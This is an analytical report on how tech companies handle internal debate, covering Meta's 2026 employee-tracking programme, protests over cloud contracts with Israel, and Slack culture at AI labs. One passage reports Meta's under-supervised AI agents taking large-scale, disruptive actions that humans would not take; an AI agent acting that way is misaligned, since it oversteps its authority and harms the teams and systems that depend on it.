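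Two smaller companies show how many people might leave over such a rule. In September 2020 Brian Armstrong, the chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, told staff that the company would not host debates on political causes unrelated to its mission. He offered at least four months' pay to anyone who wanted to leave. Robison recalls a "flood" of criticism inside and outside the company, but Armstrong reported that about 60 people, or 5% of the staff, accepted the offer.

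Basecamp, which makes project management software, fared much worse. In April 2021 its founders banned "societal and political discussions" on the company's internal system and offered up to six months' pay to employees who left. About 20 of its fewer than 60 employees left within days.

The numbers are a weak measure of how employees felt about open debate. A generous payment attracts people who were already thinking of leaving, and some who dislike the rule stay because they need the job. The two firms also adopted the rule in different circumstances. Armstrong was mainly responding to demands that Coinbase take a public position on Black Lives Matter. Basecamp's founders imposed their ban while employees were arguing about the company's own conduct, specifically a list of customers' names that colleagues had kept for years because they found the names funny. People may accept a rule against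 discussing the news more readily than one that seems designed to end an argument with their boss.

Meta also differs from both companies in what it sells. Coinbase can ban talk of elections and lose almost no information it needs about its exchange. But people post about elections, vaccines, abortion and guns on Facebook and Instagram, and Meta has to decide which posts to remove or recommend. The subjects most likely to disrupt its workplace are therefore also the ones on which its products are most likely to do harm. Meta could keep most of the ban's benefits if it let anyone post internally about how a product handles a topic, but still banned opinions on the topic itself.

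### The 2026 protest over computer tracking

In April 2026 Meta told its American employees that it would record their keystrokes, clicks and mouse movements, and occasionally capture images of their screens. It wanted the data to train AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves. The company called the programme the Model Capability Initiative (MCI) and promised not to use the data in performance reviews. European law prevented it from tracking staff in Europe the same way.

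Employees questioned Bosworth about it in an internal thread, and Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* quotes his replies. One employee worried about exposing health and financial information, since the tool could watch Gmail. Bosworth suggested not checking personal email on a work computer. Another employee asked what kind of privacy review the project had gone through, and he answered, "the usual kind?" When asked about opting out, he replied, "No there is no opt out on your work provided laptop."

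In a petition that followed, which a Hacker News user called zeroonetwothree shared in *Petition Against Meta's Model Capability Initiative*, the signatories complain that leaders first announced the programme in a group with a limited audience. They add that employees asked for the privacy reviews, including one that Meta requires before anyone processes staff data, but received no completed review. Bosworth had said that a review existed, and the signatories wanted to read it.

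The protest also moved off the internal network. On 12 May employees at several American offices found flyers in meeting rooms and toilets and on vending machines, calling Meta an "Employee Data Extraction Factory" and advertising the petition. Flyers were harder to remove than posts, which moderators could delete for everyone at once. The Next Web's *Meta employees protest new mouse-tracking software days before mass layoffs* (2026) reported that British staff were trying to form a union at the same time. The flyers cited the National Labor Relations Act, and the organisers had a stronger legal position than Zhang would have had, since monitoring at work is clearly a working condition.

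More than 1,600 employees had signed by the end of May, according to WIRED's *Meta Exposed Data Internally From Its Controversial Employee-Tracking Program*. That was about 2% of Meta's roughly 75,000 employees, a smaller share than had signed Google's Maven letter. Zuckerberg defended the programme at an all-hands, arguing that AI models improve by watching skilled people work. One employee described the situation to the BBC as "very dystopian", according to Quartz (2026).

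Meta relaxed the programme in early June, letting staff pause the tracking for up to half an hour at a time and apply for a permanent exemption. Hale (2026), in *'We have heard your concerns'*, doubted that Meta would grant every request. Opponents called the changes inadequate. The petition eventually passed 1,800 names, and the opponents demanded that Zuckerberg and his team scrap the programme "entirely, immediately, forever" (*Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired*, Business Standard, 2026).

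Meta made the larger concession after a formal incident report. Later that month, an employee discovered that the whole company could access the collected data and filed a SEV, Meta's term for an official report of a technical or security incident. The exposed material included private conversations, performance information and, according to one employee, colleagues' tax and medical records. Meta rated the incident 2 on a scale from 0 (most severe) to 5 (least severe) and began shutting down the collection, Quartz (2026) reported. Meta said it had no sign that any employee had improperly looked at the data.

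Two months of public argument had won employees a half-hour pause button, but Meta then stopped the programme after a single SEV report. The report described a specific failure that anyone with access could verify, and Meta had a procedure for handling it. In April, employees had no breach to report and could only ask on the forum what would keep the data safe. That was the right question, since Bosworth wrote in an internal post after the exposure that the programme had fallen short of the standards in its own privacy review, according to WIRED. If he had published that review in April, some of the engineers reading it might have checked the access settings earlier.

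The protest probably also made the report harder to dismiss. By June thousands of people were watching the programme, and a leak of its data was bound to anger them. "I am incensed," one wrote in an internal group. As of September the programme was still suspended, and Meta had indicated that taking part would be optional if it returned. Employees had asked Bosworth for an opt-out in April, and Meta could have fixed the access settings without offering one.

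### Warnings about AI agents and moderation

Employees also used internal posts to warn about AI systems that Meta had already deployed. In January, the company's leaders had drawn up a plan to hand much of its daily work to agents, according to *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (2026), an investigation by Katie Paul of Reuters. Infrastructure teams began to see problems within weeks. One post in March described "reliability warning signs". Another in April reported that agents without enough supervision were taking "large-scale, disruptive actions that humans are unlikely to execute", according to TechSpot.

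According to these posts, major technical and security incidents had risen 40% in a year, and the time staff spent on them had risen 70%. A June post by Bosworth showed that code changes to internal systems were up 220%, while new or improved features for users were up only 36% (The Next Web's *Meta planned to cut some teams by 60%*). Anyone who read both could reasonably suspect that the company was producing more code than it could properly check.

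Zuckerberg cancelled a second round of restructuring on 19 May, but Reuters could not establish why. The warnings and the hostility of staff may have contributed. Internal forums had filled with criticism, and the share of favourable answers in a half-yearly survey fell from 74% to 55%. When leaders avoided discussing reports of huge layoffs, employees replied to executives' posts with pictures of elephants, presumably referring to the phrase "the elephant in the room". The pictures were difficult to classify as personal attacks, and everyone in the thread could see from them that colleagues had also noticed the silence.

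The infrastructure teams were writing about systems they ran, so they had evidence and standing, and the subject was part of their job. The people who worried about AI content moderation later in the year found it harder to reach anyone. In March Meta had introduced more advanced AI to moderate Facebook and Instagram, and layoffs left some moderation teams with about half their former staff. In November employees told *The Guardian* that the AI missed nuance, especially in languages other than English, and removed legitimate posts that users then struggled to restore.

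*Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026), a summary of the *Guardian* report, adds that the monitoring group Repro Uncensored recorded 210 account takedowns in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026. Part of that rise could come from more people reporting cases to the group. Meta replied that its newer systems made 13% fewer mistakes than humans on average and found 10% more violations.

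An average error rate can improve while the rate for one group of users gets much worse. Suppose that humans wrongly judge 10% of posts in every language, and that 90% of posts are in English. If the AI wrongly judges 8% of the English posts and 15% of the others, its overall error rate is 8.7%. That is 13% lower than the humans' rate, even though the AI misjudges posts in other languages 50% more often than humans do. Meta's figure and its employees' complaint could therefore both be correct, and error rates for each language would show whether something like this had happened.

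Workplace would once have been a natural place to ask for those numbers. The insiders took their warning to a newspaper instead, and neither the summary nor *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026) describes anyone posting it on an internal forum. One employee repeatedly tried to contact particular teams about a problem, only to find that they no longer existed. Neither account connects the choice of a newspaper with the CEE. The exemption allows staff whose job covers elections to discuss them, and after the layoffs there may have been too few people left to answer.

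## Disputes over cloud contracts and the policing of internal channels, 2021 to 2025

Google, Microsoft and Amazon rent computing power and storage to governments. Between 2021 and 2025, some of their employees objected to having the Israeli state and its military as a customer. Their suspicions were harder to check than those of Meta's staff, who could in principle have examined a sample of the posts their company removed. Cloud providers usually promise not to look at what their customers store, so an engineer may know that a defence ministry is buying a lot of storage without knowing what it keeps there.

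### Project Nimbus and the Google sit-ins

In May 2021 Google announced it would take part in Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract, shared with Amazon, to supply cloud computing to Israel's government and military. Four months earlier, Google's lawyers, policy staff and outside consultants had warned executives that the services might contribute to "the facilitation of human rights violations", according to *Google worried Israeli contract could enable human rights violations*, a 2024 New York Times report published in Deccan Herald. The consultants advised Google to withhold AI tools from Israel's military and to write its AI principles into the contract. Google made the tools available anyway, and the Israeli government did not add the principles.

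Israel agreed that Google could suspend customers who broke its terms of service. But according to an internal document in The Intercept's *Google Worried It Couldn’t Control How Israel Uses Project Nimbus, Files Reveal* (2025), Google expected to have "very limited visibility" into what those customers were doing, which would make its terms hard to enforce. The Intercept (2024) also found that Nimbus ran under "adjusted" terms that Google and Israel had drafted together.

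The members of a planned "Classified Team" would probably have been the Google employees best placed to notice misuse. They were to be Israeli nationals with security clearances, and they would receive information from Israel that they could not share with Google or post on Memegen.

Google says Nimbus is not meant for "highly sensitive, classified or military workloads" connected with weapons or intelligence. But it expected $525 million from the defence ministry by 2028, more than twice what it expected from the rest of the central government. That revenue could be consistent with Google's statement, since a defence ministry also needs services such as email and payroll.

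Google and Amazon employees objected in writing to the companies' cloud contract with Israel in October 2021, and the dispute grew after the war in Gaza began in October 2023. On 16 April 2024, protesters held sit-ins at Google's offices in New York and in Sunnyvale, California, where they occupied the office of Thomas Kurian, the head of the cloud division, for 10 hours. Police arrested nine people. Google fired 28 employees within two days, according to *Sundar Pichai fires 28 Google workers for staging sit-in protest* (Alba and Love, 2024). *Google fires more employees over protest of cloud contract with Israel* (Axios, 2024) put the total at about 50.

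Chris Rackow, Google's head of security, told staff that the protest had "made co-workers feel threatened", J. Weekly reported. Google said that everyone it fired had been "personally and definitively involved in disruptive activity" inside its buildings, according to Quartz. By that account, it fired people for occupying offices rather than for anything they had posted.

Days later, Pichai announced in *Building for our AI future* that Google would reorganise its AI teams. He also praised the company's "vibrant, open discussion" but told employees not to use Google as a "personal platform" or to "fight over disruptive issues or debate politics". He wrote that colleagues should not feel unsafe at work and that Google had a duty to be an objective source of information for all its users. That duty is particularly important for a search company, because people who see its staff taking sides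 may stop trusting its results. Pichai promised more testing of AI products, but he did not explain how an employee with doubts about a contract should raise them.

The protesters expressed opinions about the war, but they also made a checkable claim that Google would struggle to know whether Israel was misusing its services. Google's own advisers had reached much the same conclusion in documents from 2021. The protesters could not cite those documents because reporters revealed them only in December 2024 and May 2025, after the dismissals.

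The documents support the worry about oversight but do not show that Israel used Google's cloud to harm anyone, and Google denies that this happened. In 2025 the board of Google's parent company, Alphabet, recommended that shareholders vote against an independent audit of such risks, arguing that existing human rights checks were enough.

### Google changes Memegen and its question tool

Google's staff also used Memegen to argue about the war and vote down posts they disagreed with. In the second half of 2023, moderators saw a sharp rise in complaints about colleagues' posts, WRAL reported. In February 2024 Google started work on removing the thumbs-down button and the public popularity figures. It said employees had complained that down-votes made them feel bad and that the figures made the board too competitive.

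Removing the thumbs-down may help an unpopular warning stay visible. If a board ranks posts by likes minus dislikes, a post about Nimbus with 300 likes and 280 dislikes ranks below a joke about lunch with 25 likes and no dislikes. Without dislikes, the Nimbus post ranks well above the joke, and its opponents can no longer agree to vote it down.

Hiding the figures would weaken a warning, but Google may not have fully carried out that part of the plan, since 404 Media could still report upvote counts for particular memes in May 2026.

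Some employees feared that Memegen would become a dull corporate noticeboard. More than 4,000 liked a post joking that five minutes on Memegen before work were "the best 2 hours of my day". Google still let employees mock the company and its policies, as long as they did not attack individuals or use abusive language.

Google also barred political posts from the board in 2024, after the arguments about Gaza. Langley's *Googlers poke fun at a policy against making election memes* quotes a notice telling users that Memegen "isn't a place for personal political opinions or statements". After the US presidential election that November, one of the top posts was a mock newspaper with the headline "Nothing Happened." Another joked that a political opinion was allowed only if it came from the "C-suite" (top executives). Google said employees had asked for changes to moderation and found political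 topics distracting.

Banning election memes probably does little harm to safety, because they rarely contain information about a product. The notice was narrower than Meta's list of forbidden subjects. An employee who reported that Google's search engine was giving voters the wrong polling date would be describing a fault, not expressing a "personal political opinion", though a hurried moderator might confuse the two.

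The change to the all-hands meeting probably matters more to someone with a technical doubt. Ask, the AI system that replaced Dory in April 2024, groups and summarises employees' questions. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that employees can still read the original questions but can vote only on the summaries, which leaders then answer.

Google said the summaries reduced repetition. It also said that fewer than 1% of employees had asked a question at the meetings in 2023, and that twice as many were asking and voting after the change. But participation can rise even if the answers become less useful.

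Suppose Ines had asked whether anyone had compared the 500 test questions with the chatbot's training data, and nine colleagues had asked vaguer questions about testing. A fair summary of all ten might be "How do we make sure our tests are reliable?" An executive could answer that at length without mentioning the overlap.

Google employees made a similar complaint. One said leaders were trying to "avoid engaging with any specifics" in individual questions. Google denied that Ask softened questions and said executives still faced direct questions on difficult subjects. Another employee thought the wording hardly mattered, because executives had been giving vague answers for years.

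### Microsoft filters its email

Microsoft employees argued about the Gaza war in internal chatrooms, meetings with human resources and question sessions with executives, according to Day and Ford's 2025 Bloomberg report, *Microsoft asked FBI for help tracking Palestinian protests*. Jewish employees described a troubling rise in antisemitism. Palestinian employees and their supporters accused executives of ignoring their welfare and the war. In 2024 Microsoft fired two employees who had organised a vigil for Palestinians killed in Gaza, citing breaches of company policy.

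In February 2025 the Associated Press reported that the Israeli military's use of Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, had risen sharply at the start of the war. A group called No Azure for Apartheid wanted Microsoft to end its contracts with Israel. According to Windows Central's *Is my work killing kids?*, more than 1,500 employees signed its petition, less than 1% of the company's staff of over 200,000. After a protest at Microsoft's 50th anniversary event in April, two employees each emailed thousands of colleagues. On 19 May Joe Lopez, a firmware engineer, interrupted a speech by the chief executive, Satya Nadella, and then sent a mass email. Microsoft fired him that evening.

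Two days later, employees noticed that emails containing "Palestine", "Gaza", "apartheid" or "genocide" were arriving hours late or not at all. The Intercept (2025) reported that in employees' tests, messages containing "Palestinian", "Israel" or deliberate misspellings of "Palestine" went through.

Microsoft confirmed that it had acted to reduce the emails. *Microsoft is reducing ‘politically focused emails’ after employees discovered messages mentioning ‘Palestine’* (Nolan, 2025) reports that a spokesperson called "unsolicited email to large numbers of employees" inappropriate and said the company had a forum for people who had opted in to such discussions.

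That complaint about mass email is fair, because employees can leave a channel or ignore a thread, but a mass email lands in everyone's inbox. Lopez's recipients may well have included Israeli colleagues, who could reasonably have taken his words about "ethnic cleansing" as an accusation against their families. They could not reply to the same audience without sending another mass email.

The filter was a poor remedy, though, because it could have obstructed formal reports as well as protests. The Intercept reported that it affected all emails mentioning Palestine, including those to only a few people. An engineer's private email to a company lawyer about data from Gaza, for example, might never have arrived.

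Microsoft's "Palestine" email block also did not reliably stop protests. On 23 May, Nisreen Jaradat, a support engineer, got past it and emailed thousands of colleagues, The Verge reported in *Microsoft employee bypasses ‘Palestine’ block to email thousands of staff in protest*. Microsoft could have addressed mass email more directly by limiting who could write to its largest lists.

Jaradat, who was campaigning against Microsoft, wrote that the company had deleted questions from sessions with executives and shut down posts in Viva Engage channels meant for questions to senior leaders. Day and Ford also found, from employees and internal documents, that Microsoft had deleted some posts about the protests. They reported that nearly all the top-ranked questions for a company-wide meeting in May concerned Israel, and that executives did not address the subject.

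Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told Bloomberg that employees were welcome to discuss the issue, but that the company had to enforce rules about where they did so. Microsoft reinstated two people it had suspended for sending mass emails. In August it fired two others who had joined a protest inside its headquarters, so it seems to have treated in-person disruption more severely than mass emails.

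### What Microsoft's reviews found

Most of Lopez's email was a moral appeal, but he raised one factual point that Microsoft could have clarified. Days earlier, the company had acknowledged giving Israel's defence ministry "special access" to its technology beyond the normal contract. Lopez asked whether this had happened only once and what the ministry was doing with the access. He also guessed, without offering evidence, that much of the data on Azure came from illegal mass surveillance. He wrote that nobody needed an internal audit to know that a major customer was committing crimes against humanity.

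Jaradat was less careful with facts. She put the number of Palestinians killed at an estimated 400,000, when The Intercept's figure that week was over 53,000.

In a statement on 15 May, Microsoft (2025) had described the special access as limited emergency help with rescuing hostages after Hamas's attack on 7 October 2023. It reported that an internal review and an outside firm had found "no evidence to date" that anyone had used its technology to target or harm people in Gaza. It cautioned that it could not see what customers did on their own servers, or what Israel's defence ministry did on other companies' clouds.

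On 6 August *The Guardian* published a much more specific allegation, that Unit 8200, Israel's military surveillance agency, was using a separate area of Azure to store recordings of millions of Palestinian phone calls a day (Davies and Abraham, 2025, *Microsoft Azure allegedly enables indiscriminate mass surveillance of the Palestinian population*). Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate, saying the article raised "additional and precise allegations".

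Seven weeks after the article appeared, Smith told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the article. The evidence included information about the defence ministry's use of AI services and of Azure storage in the Netherlands. Microsoft had therefore disabled specific storage and AI services.

The investigators worked from Microsoft's own financial statements, internal documents, emails and chat messages, and never opened the customer's files. Some of the evidence must therefore have been inside the company already. The Dutch storage was also on Microsoft's own cloud, which was not among the blind spots the company had listed in May.

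Smith thanked *The Guardian* and said some of the newspaper's sources outside Microsoft had information that the company could not access because of its privacy commitments to customers. Some employees probably knew part of the story too. Ynetnews' *What is happening at Microsoft Israel?*, which summarises *The Guardian*'s findings, states that engineers were asked not to mention Unit 8200 by name. Secrecy kept the people with direct knowledge out of the open discussion, as it had with Dragonfly at Google.

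Lopez's guess about surveillance was at least partly right. His more serious accusation, that Azure was helping to kill civilians, remains unproven. *The Guardian*'s sources linked the stored calls to the planning of air strikes, but Microsoft does not address that link in its published findings. A colleague who had only Lopez's email would have had no good way to tell the accurate guess from the rest.

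Microsoft said it began its first review in response to concerns from employees and the public about press reports. It began the second in response to one detailed article. Pressure was apparently enough to make the company investigate, but it found the problem only after someone told it which unit and what kind of data to look for.

The cut-off was partial, and Microsoft continued to provide the ministry with software, cloud services and help with cybersecurity. Human Rights Watch (2025) and other groups called on the company to suspend any business that contributed to abuses by the Israeli military. In October, Scott Sutfin-Glowski, an engineer with 13 years at Microsoft, resigned and wrote to colleagues that most of the 635 or more Israeli military subscriptions in the Associated Press report were still active, a claim that anyone with access to the accounts could have checked.

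### Microsoft adds a formal route

On 5 November 2025 Smith announced a new way for employees to report concerns about how Microsoft develops its technology and how customers use it. Employees already used the company's Integrity Portal to report misconduct, legal problems and security issues. They could now choose "Trusted Technology Review" as the type of report, according to the message GeekWire obtained. They could report anonymously, and Microsoft's ban on retaliation applied.

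Microsoft added in its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* that the group running the portal would follow up on reports and pass them to other teams where appropriate. The company planned to cover this reporting route in annual training and give employees clearer guidance on when to raise a concern. It was also strengthening its checks before signing national security contracts and reviewing how it manages employees' security clearances in some countries.

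The new route would suit an engineer whose managers had told her not to name Unit 8200. She could report what she knew without exposing herself or the customer's secrets to 200,000 colleagues, and the people who received her report could look at business records she could not open. A post on Viva Engage would have had neither advantage, and a moderator might have deleted it.

But employees are supposed to use the route to report practices that may violate company policy, so someone who thinks the policy itself is too weak needs another place to argue. Colleagues also cannot see a report in the portal, so they cannot add evidence to it or learn that others share their doubt. Smith did not promise to publish the number of reports or their outcomes, information that would have let staff judge whether the route worked.

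A formal route also depends on accurate information from the offices closest to the customer. In May 2026 Microsoft announced that Alon Haimovich, the head of its Israeli business, would step down. Ynetnews attributed his departure to a further review of the branch's work with the defence ministry, which examined whether the branch had reported reliably to headquarters. Microsoft declined to comment on that account. If the account is right, an anonymous report straight to headquarters could be valuable because it would bypass local managers.

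### Amazon removes posts from Slack

Amazon's best-known case is a clearer example of a company firing someone over posts. On 8 September 2025 Ahmed Shahrour, a Palestinian software engineer in its Whole Foods business, posted a letter in dozens of Slack channels demanding that Amazon end its contracts with the Israeli government, and emailed chief executive Andy Jassy and other leaders. He told O'Donovan (2025), in *Amazon engineer suspended after call to cut ties with Israel*, that Amazon had deactivated his accounts and suspended him with pay within hours.

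Amazon also removed the posts, and Shahrour said the company did not tell him which policies they had broken, according to Newsio (2025). Amazon had recently warned another engineer who shared an article, according to the same report.

Five weeks later Amazon fired Shahrour. Palmer reported in *Amazon fires employee for protesting company’s work with Israel* that Amazon now cited its policies on conduct, written communication and acceptable use of company systems. The company accused him of misusing its resources, including by posting "numerous non-work-related messages" about the conflict. A spokesperson said Amazon did not tolerate discrimination, harassment or threatening language. Shahrour called the dismissal retaliation and said it was meant to protect the contract from internal scrutiny.

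Amazon had grounds for concern about harassment. GeekWire (2025) reported that Shahrour had urged colleagues to join an "intifada" against the contract. The word refers to Palestinian uprisings against Israeli occupation, and Israeli colleagues who remember the suicide bombings of the early 2000s could easily have found it threatening. He had also posted the same letter across dozens of channels, which is closer to mass email than to starting a discussion in one place. Shahrour said some colleagues had harassed him.

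Amazon's claim that the messages were unrelated to work is less convincing, because they concerned one of its own contracts. A rule that treats criticism of a contract as "non-work-related" could also apply to an engineer's post with evidence that a customer was breaking Amazon's terms. Removing a post also removes the replies, where someone who knew more might have corrected or confirmed it.

Shahrour does not seem to have had such evidence. His letter accused Amazon of complicity in the war through Project Nimbus, according to Arab News' *Amazon suspends Palestinian employee over protest against Israeli ties*. The contract was already publicly known, and a Whole Foods engineer was unlikely to know how Israel used it. He argued for ending it mainly on moral grounds.

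Amazon has not released findings that confirm or refute his accusation. It has said little about Nimbus except that the company provides technology to customers "wherever they are located". The digital rights group EFF wrote that Amazon had not acknowledged its request for information.

The question became more pressing less than three weeks after his suspension, when Microsoft cut off Unit 8200. Intelligence sources told *The Guardian* that the unit planned to move its data to Amazon's cloud, according to an extract published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Amazon did not respond to the newspaper. JNS reported that by May 2026 Israel had moved some of its defence systems to Amazon and Google, though this does not establish that the recordings of phone calls were moved there.

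## Slack, memo and document culture at AI labs, 2021 to 2026

Amazon deleted an engineer's protest from Slack, but managers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, say they want staff to contradict the chief executive there. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, also relies on Slack but divides it into areas with different permissions. Nearly everything the public knows about debate inside these labs comes from current and former staff.

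### Anthropic's notebooks and Amodei's talks

In April 2026, Amol Avasare, Anthropic's head of growth, described the company's Slack in the Lenny's Newsletter podcast episode *Head of Growth (Anthropic)*. He said every employee has a "notebook", a channel that works like a personal Twitter feed, where they post thoughts and work in progress and colleagues can join and reply. He said anyone could join the researchers' notebooks and learn whatever they wanted. He also called Slack "a whole maze" in which people could lose a lot of time.

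A notebook belongs to one person, unlike a mailing list, which covers a subject, or a Dory question, which was tied to a meeting. This probably makes it easier to post a half-formed worry, since the author doesn't have to find the right channel or decide that the worry deserves the attention of thousands of people. But only people who follow the notebook are likely to see the post. If Ines had written about her chatbot's test in a notebook with 40 followers, the colleague from customer support who knew about the wrong doses might not have seen it.

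Dario Amodei, the chief executive, has a notebook too, and Avasare said that staff "can just argue with Dario" there. After one all-hands, an employee wrote in it that they did not like how Amodei had phrased something, and a big debate followed. Avasare said the company encourages people to challenge leaders publicly, and that this builds trust.

He did not say what the remark was about, whether Amodei replied or whether anything changed. The employee also seems to have objected to how Amodei said it, which is closer to a grievance than to a safety concern. Someone who can safely tell the chief executive that he phrased something badly may also feel able to tell him that a test is flawed, but the second complaint needs evidence and someone whose job is to check it.

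Leaders also use the notebooks to spread their own views. Avasare, who wants his team to give up some growth for the sake of safety, had recently posted about being comfortable with "leaving money on the table". New engineers on his team read the post and understood that Anthropic worked differently from their previous employers. He said such posts prevent "drift" in a fast-growing company. But new employees who read the leaders' notebooks also learn which opinions are welcome, and that could make it harder to post an unwelcome one.

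Amodei described how he communicates with staff in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, when Anthropic had about 2,500 employees. Every two weeks he speaks to the whole company for an hour from a three- or four-page document, then takes questions. The talks cover Anthropic's models and products, the industry and geopolitics. Staff call them the "Dario Vision Quest", a name he tried to resist. He said he also posts and comments a lot in his Slack channel, though he wouldn't call his internal writing essays. He wanted a reputation for telling staff the truth and avoiding "corpo speak", and said he could be "entirely unfiltered" with people he trusted.

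Some of Amodei's posts answer concerns from internal surveys. This is promising because employees can use a survey to raise worries that nobody wants to post under their own name. When Amodei answers one in his channel, readers learn that some of their colleagues have that worry.

Amodei also told Patel he feared that someone would come into his office with a half-page memo and give him two minutes to choose between two options, and that this would turn out to be the most consequential decision he ever made. Employees would have no time to post doubts about such a decision on a forum, though an earlier post might help if he had read and remembered it.

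Old documents also stay in circulation at Anthropic. Avasare had recently come across one from 2021, in which co-founder Ben Mann argued for concentrating on AI coding a few months after the company began. An employee who finds such a document can compare the original reasons for a decision with what has happened since, which would also be useful for a decision to accept a particular risk.

### Claude reads the channels too

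Avasare connects Claude to Slack to keep up with his team. He asks it what his direct reports did that week, has it compare this with the team's goals and transcripts of their discussions, and asks what feedback to give them. He also has it guess what his own manager would say about his work. Avasare called the feedback "hit or miss" and compared Claude to a coach who is sometimes drunk. A colleague who leads the enterprise team used Claude to find several places where teams were about to duplicate work or work toward conflicting goals.

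The colleague's discovery comes closest in these accounts to pooling evidence through an open Slack. Software connected facts that were spread across teams and that the teams had not put together. The same method might have linked Ines's note about the repeated questions to the complaints about wrong doses, even if neither team followed the other. It would also help people who have too much to read. But Avasare talked about using it for coordination and management, and did not mention anyone searching Slack for neglected safety doubts.

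One drawback is that a manager who gets a weekly summary of what each person wrote will see sceptical remarks he would otherwise have missed, and the people making them know it. When Rachitsky observed that the notebooks supply data for everyone's AI agents, Avasare agreed. An employee who knows that an AI agent will read every post might reasonably word a doubt more carefully, or raise it in person instead.

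### OpenAI's Slack and its partitions

Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who helped launch OpenAI's coding agent Codex, joined the company in May 2024 and left about a year later. In *Reflections on OpenAI*, he wrote that "everything, and I mean everything, runs on Slack" and that he received roughly ten emails in his whole time there. Senior executives regularly joined discussions. He found the volume of messages very distracting until he organized his channels and notifications.

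OpenAI grew from a little over 1,000 people to more than 3,000 in his first year, which put him among the longest-serving 30%. Most of his colleagues had been there for about a year or less. Newcomers gain the most from searchable channels because they don't yet know whom to ask. They are also the least likely to know that a colleague has already raised the same doubt and got a good answer.

An active Slack did not stop teams from duplicating one another's work. French-Owen recalled three or four prototypes of Codex and half a dozen code libraries that did similar jobs. He attributed this to a culture, which he mostly admired, of starting projects without asking permission. Teams that can overlook or ignore a colleague's rival prototype can also overlook or ignore a colleague's warning.

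He also noticed that researchers chose problems that interested them and were unlikely to work on ones that people considered boring or "solved". That could make some safety doubts much harder to pursue. Rechecking an old test for errors, for example, is dull, and it means questioning work that everyone thought was finished.

French-Owen called OpenAI "a very secretive place". He could not tell anyone in detail what he was working on. The company had several Slack workspaces with different permissions, and it guarded its revenue and spending figures even more closely. He attributed the secrecy to outside attention. Strangers ran bots that checked for signs of new features, and he regularly read news about OpenAI in the press before the company announced it to staff.

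He did not say whether "anyone" included his colleagues. Either way, separate workspaces would keep some employees from reading what others wrote. OpenAI's staff could therefore talk a great deal on Slack while only the people building an unreleased model knew of a doubt about it.

French-Owen found more safety work at OpenAI than its critics had led him to expect, most of it on practical risks such as hate speech, self-harm and biological weapons. He thought the company should publish more of it. He did not describe anyone raising a safety doubt on Slack.

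Google DeepMind and Meta's AI unit are parts of much larger companies, so their researchers presumably use the parent companies' forums and follow their rules. Despite those forums, many DeepMind staff had apparently not heard of Google's 2026 contract with the Pentagon.

### How good the evidence is

Amodei's own account is weak evidence of his candour. Avasare had no friends at Anthropic when he joined and doubted that it was as serious about its mission as it claimed, which makes his enthusiasm a little more persuasive. But as head of growth, he is a senior manager at a company that competes fiercely for recruits. He compared working there to playing for Real Madrid and said he had not met any colleague who had "checked out", but colleagues who keep their doubts private would be unlikely to tell him. The podcast's page also discloses that Rachitsky may be an investor in the companies discussed.

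French-Owen had more freedom to criticise, and he did criticise the company's messy code and slow tests. But he also thanked many former colleagues by name and wrote that he might go back. He saw OpenAI mostly from within one part of its engineering staff, and said there was no single OpenAI experience.

Press coverage makes the evidence look broader than it is. Digital Today, a Korean technology site, repeated Business Insider's summary of Avasare's podcast, so all three accounts of the argument in Amodei's notebook come from Avasare. Digital Today sensibly added that how responsibly a company reviews the issues people raise matters more than openness itself.

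*Anthropic's Dario Amodei says he spends up to 40% of his time* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) draws on Amodei's interview with Patel and compares his style with the "radical transparency" of Ray Dalio, founder of the investment firm Bridgewater. Dalio encourages staff to criticise even senior colleagues. Some critics think such bluntness makes people more guarded, since people who expect a harsh public answer may not ask.

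None of these accounts includes data on how staff use the channels, whereas Google at least disclosed how few employees asked questions at its all-hands meetings. If 25 of Anthropic's 2,500 employees regularly argued with Amodei in his notebook, it would look lively even though the other 99% of the company stayed silent.

In the month of Amodei's interview, Anthropic dropped a pledge to stop training its AI beyond a certain level of capability unless it could guarantee that its safety measures were adequate. It cited competition and a lack of regulation, Quiroz-Gutierrez reported. The staff's posts about that decision, and any changes leaders made because of them, would be much more informative than an argument about Amodei's phrasing.

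### The leaked post of March 2026

On 27 February 2026, during a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over military uses of Claude, President Trump announced that the government would stop using Anthropic's products. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label that restricts military contractors' use of a supplier. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon the same day. Within hours, Amodei wrote about these events in an internal post.

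The post stayed inside the company until the following Wednesday, when the news site The Information obtained it. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO apologizes for leaked memo calling OpenAI staff 'gullible'* that Amodei also called OpenAI's approach to the deal "safety theater", its supporters "Twitter morons" and statements by its chief executive, Sam Altman, "straight up lies". Some people who had sympathised with Anthropic objected that many OpenAI employees had signed open letters supporting Anthropic's position.

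Amodei apologised for the post's tone the next day in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He said that Anthropic had not leaked the post, and that it was six days out of date and did not reflect his "careful or considered views". He did not address its claims individually.

It is unclear how much harm the leak did. Albergotti (2026), in *Anthropic's Amodei grows up on the job*, cited people familiar with the talks who said the White House had been looking for a way to calm the dispute, and that the post infuriated officials and encouraged them to carry out the threat. Axios' *Scoop* on the apology also said the post had jeopardized negotiations. But Hegseth had announced the designation five days before the leak, so the leak cannot have prompted that announcement. The formal letter reached Anthropic on the day the post leaked, leaving little time for the post to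 influence it.

Public accounts of the post were also less precise than the post itself. Albergotti wrote that Amodei had called Trump a petty dictator. In the phrase Nolan quoted, Amodei accused Altman of "dictator-style praise to Trump", which insults Trump too but is mainly an attack on Altman. Colleagues could check the full post, but most people in Washington presumably saw only the excerpts.

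Albergotti argued that Anthropic had outgrown this kind of candour. In the company's early days, Amodei played the "wise professor" on Slack and trusted a small staff to keep his thoughts confidential. Now "every word uttered by its CEO is a potential news story", and Albergotti thought a post like this one would obviously leak. He also saw little need for the post, since everyone at the company already knew how Amodei felt from his public protest.

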